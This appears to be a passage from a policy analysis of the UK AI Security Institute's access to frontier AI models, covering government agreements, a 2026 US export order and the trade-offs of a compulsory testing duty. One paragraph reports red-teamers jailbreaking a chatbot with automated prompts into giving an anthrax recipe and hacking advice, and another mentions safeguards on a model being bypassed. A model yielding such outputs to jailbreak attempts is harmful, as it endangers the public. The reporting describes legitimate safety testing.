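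The agreement with Google DeepMind followed on 11 December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers scientific research and preparation for much more powerful AI. It runs for 36 months, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025), so it should end in late 2028. The government's press release says it is voluntary and includes no financial commitments. On the same day, the company announced more safety research with AISI in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025).

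Public contracts normally create firmer obligations. The government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, which will first help people find work and training. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system alone. That should make the government less dependent on Anthropic's staff. But the assistant runs on Claude, so officials would have to adapt it to another model if Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic would probably not lose much revenue by withdrawing, but it would lose a customer that other governments notice.

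The largest sum is for a biosecurity laboratory that ministers announced in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million and the government £100 million, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Officials said the laboratory would help develop medical countermeasures to new pathogens. It isn't clear whether the companies have made a binding promise, or whether their share is all cash or includes free use of their models. Because the £200 million is a maximum, they could also give much less.

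| Arrangement | Legal force | What Britain would lose if it ended | What the developer would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three memoranda | None | Joint research and help with public services | Goodwill and easier access to ministers |
| GOV.UK assistant | Contract | Anthropic's engineers, and Claude unless it kept separate access | A prominent public customer |
| Biosecurity laboratory | Unclear | Up to £200 million | Influence over the project and credit for funding it |
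| AISI testing | None | Early warning of what new models can do | Expert testing and credible outside findings |

The £200 million is about three times AISI's yearly budget, so a threat to withdraw it would worry ministers. It is a modest sum for the companies, less than $300 million between them at current exchange rates, while their combined revenue from British customers is probably at least $1.6 billion a year. The money gives them some influence over a government that may regulate them, but little reason to stay in Britain.

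### What AISI offers a developer

AISI's staff are its main attraction. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, its 100 or more technical specialists come from universities, safety organisations and the developers, and many took a pay cut to join. The column puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the Treasury spread that evenly over three years, AISI's budget would rise by about 60%.

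A New York Times profile, published by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes the work that AISI's funding supports. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, AISI's red-teamers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. They also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said of the companies that fix such faults, "They actually strengthen their system with us."

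AISI works with British intelligence agencies on emerging threats, and some of its staff came from them. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't easily learn what a hostile state is trying to build. But AISI may be unable to share much of what it learns from the agencies. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI mention sharing knowledge about models and their risks, but they don't mention classified material. American agencies could also brief American companies directly.

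AISI can also make a developer's claims more believable. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had declined to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts cited them widely. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Bloomberg columnist that AISI would be "a good candidate" to evaluate developers' systems.

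Yet a developer can ignore unfavourable findings. In a Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch and that the company had released it anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model but didn't address the claim about its release. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if AISI's methods worked only for particular requests.

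A testing duty would leave most of these benefits in place, because AISI would still find faults for developers to fix. But some developers might do only what the law requires, handing over the required version for the required number of days without lending their engineers or discussing early results. Britain could therefore get guaranteed access to more models but learn less about some of them.

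### The American export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos or Fable. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

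American officials had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. It also pointed out that AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic could cite AISI's involvement in its defence, but that involvement didn't prevent the directive.

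On 26 June, Washington relaxed the order to let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Washington ended the controls on both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

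The order's legal reasoning could have a longer effect than the order itself. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers. If the courts accept the new interpretation, AISI could need an American licence, which no British statute could grant, to test any model that Washington chose to control, even if the model stayed on the developer's servers.

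The order may have had as much to do with Anthropic as with its models. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the administration was targeting the company. Whatever the motive, British customers lost the models. Moving researchers from London to California wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the order depended on their nationality, not where they worked.

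In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko warned that America would restrict access again. He wanted Britain to train its own model, for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister pointed instead to £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware, which she said would give Britain technologies that other countries need. Hardware may give ministers bargaining power in future, but it wouldn't have restored access to Fable that June.

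### The interruption that autumn

Tarassenko was proved right within three months. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of American organisations and didn't give it to AISI. The Financial Times reported this, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it with Burnham in the Commons on 9 September. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

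On 22 September Burnham met Trump in New York. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 that day, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

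A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release, so the policy can't have been a complete ban. The official may have meant that American testers go first and allies follow. The stated reason was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

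Accounts of how much access AISI lost also differ. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated the request as covering the models launched on 22 September, while Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Washington had "blocked" foreign testers altogether. Politico and Bloomberg described only a request, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is known to have acknowledged missing.

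On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to "retain access". Argon was the only model he named, and Google wasn't one of the companies that the White House had reportedly asked to wait. AISI's access to Argon is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing everything. Narayan was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

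### The alternative to a duty

The events of 2026 suggest that Britain could lose its access to models even without a testing duty, because a company changes its mind or Washington intervenes. People who fear that a duty would drive developers away often assume that this access would otherwise continue. The models a duty might delay or keep out should be weighed against the tests AISI would miss without one.

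However, a duty might not have helped in 2026. Anthropic didn't offer Mythos 5.1 to British organisations, so a duty triggered by supply in Britain wouldn't have applied to it. AISI had already tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the export order arrived. A duty would be most useful against a developer that sells a model in Britain and refuses to let AISI test it, when its own government hasn't told it to refuse. The autumn episode is good evidence that AISI can lose voluntary access, but much weaker evidence that a British law would prevent that.

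A duty could still strengthen Britain's position in talks with Washington. Under the voluntary arrangement, an American company loses no sales if AISI has to wait. If the company couldn't launch in Britain until AISI had finished testing, it would have a reason to ask its own government to hurry. Britain accounts for only a few per cent of the company's sales, so the pressure would be mild, but there is hardly any now.

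### When the two governments disagree

The case against a testing duty is stronger if British law requires a test that Washington opposes. A developer could then defy one government or avoid the conflict by keeping the model out of Britain. American companies would usually obey Washington, which has far more power over them.

If Washington only insists on going first, the developer can obey both governments. It would complete the American review, launch at home, then give AISI the model and launch in Britain when the test ended. Because AISI could no longer test while the developer prepared its launch, the British launch would trail the American one by the full length of the test. That delay would be three to eight days if the test took as long as the published AISI tests of Claude models, or about four weeks if the law allowed 20 business days.

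In the earlier example, a new model brings in $500 million a month for six months and Britain supplies 4% of sales, or $20 million a month. Suppose Washington made AISI wait three months after the American launch and the test then took a month. The developer would still earn $40 million in Britain from the model's last two months, more than the $15 million the test would cost. If the total wait reached five months, it would earn only $20 million and the test would barely be worth paying for. A model with a shorter life would reach that point sooner.

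The worst case for Britain is a permanent conflict in which Washington lets British customers use a model but forbids AISI to test it. A developer that wanted to obey both governments would have to withhold the model, and the British duty would be partly to blame, because the model would have been on sale without it. This could happen because AISI may want to test a version with its safeguards switched off, which is more dangerous than the one customers get. Even so, it would be odd for Washington to trust millions of British customers with a model but not the British government's testers.

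An exception for developers whose own government forbids the test would avoid this, but the September episode shows that it would be hard to write, because the White House made a request, not a legal order. If the law excused only legal prohibitions, a company in Anthropic's position would have to anger the White House or give up its British launch. If it also excused informal requests, a developer that disliked the test could encourage officials to make one. Requiring written notice from the foreign government would make that harder, since officials would have to take responsibility for the refusal.

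### American pressure on Britain

Washington could also put pressure on Britain directly. The two governments signed a technology agreement, the Tech Prosperity Deal, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they agreed to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". American officials could argue that compulsory testing goes against the spirit of that phrase, although the wording doesn't rule it out.

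On 11 December 2025 the British government credited the deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment commitments in November alone. Within days, newspapers in both countries reported that Washington had suspended the deal over wider trade disputes, including British food standards and a tax on digital companies. It is unclear whether the deal has since taken effect. The suspension suggests that Washington will use technology agreements to bargain over trade, and that Britain can lose the benefits of these agreements even if it passes no AI law.

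In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. When Burnham proposed global AI principles in September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But no American official appears to have publicly threatened Britain over a testing duty.

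The closest precedent is Britain's order to Apple over encrypted backups. The Trump administration opposed the order and later said Britain had dropped it. A testing duty would give Washington weaker grounds for complaint, because American officials already review new models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for compulsory rules in the United States. But nearly all the companies covered would be American, so a president could easily call the duty discriminatory. Ministers could weaken that complaint by applying the same threshold to Chinese and British developers.

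American tariffs would mostly hurt British exporters, and limits on chip exports would hurt British data centres. Neither would give OpenAI a reason to withhold a model, unless officials also pressed the company to invest elsewhere. Such retaliation is therefore mainly a diplomatic problem for ministers, and it could stop them from legislating even if every developer were willing to comply.

### Telling the causes apart

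If Britain passed a duty and a model was then not released there, critics would probably blame the duty. They could check by looking at American allies without one, such as Canada and Australia. If the model were missing there too, an American restriction or the company's general release policy would be a more likely cause. The duty would be the leading explanation if the model were on sale in both countries and missing only from Britain. Mythos 5.1 was unavailable everywhere outside the United States, so a British duty, had there been one, would have been a poor explanation for its absence from Britain.

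It is harder to tell a developer's own decision from one that its government forced on it. Anthropic had to obey the June export order. With Mythos 5.1, it wrote only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was its own. A company that wanted to avoid a British test might welcome a White House request it could cite as the reason. If OpenAI and Google launched similar models in Britain under the same American policy while Anthropic held back, the decision would probably be Anthropic's own.
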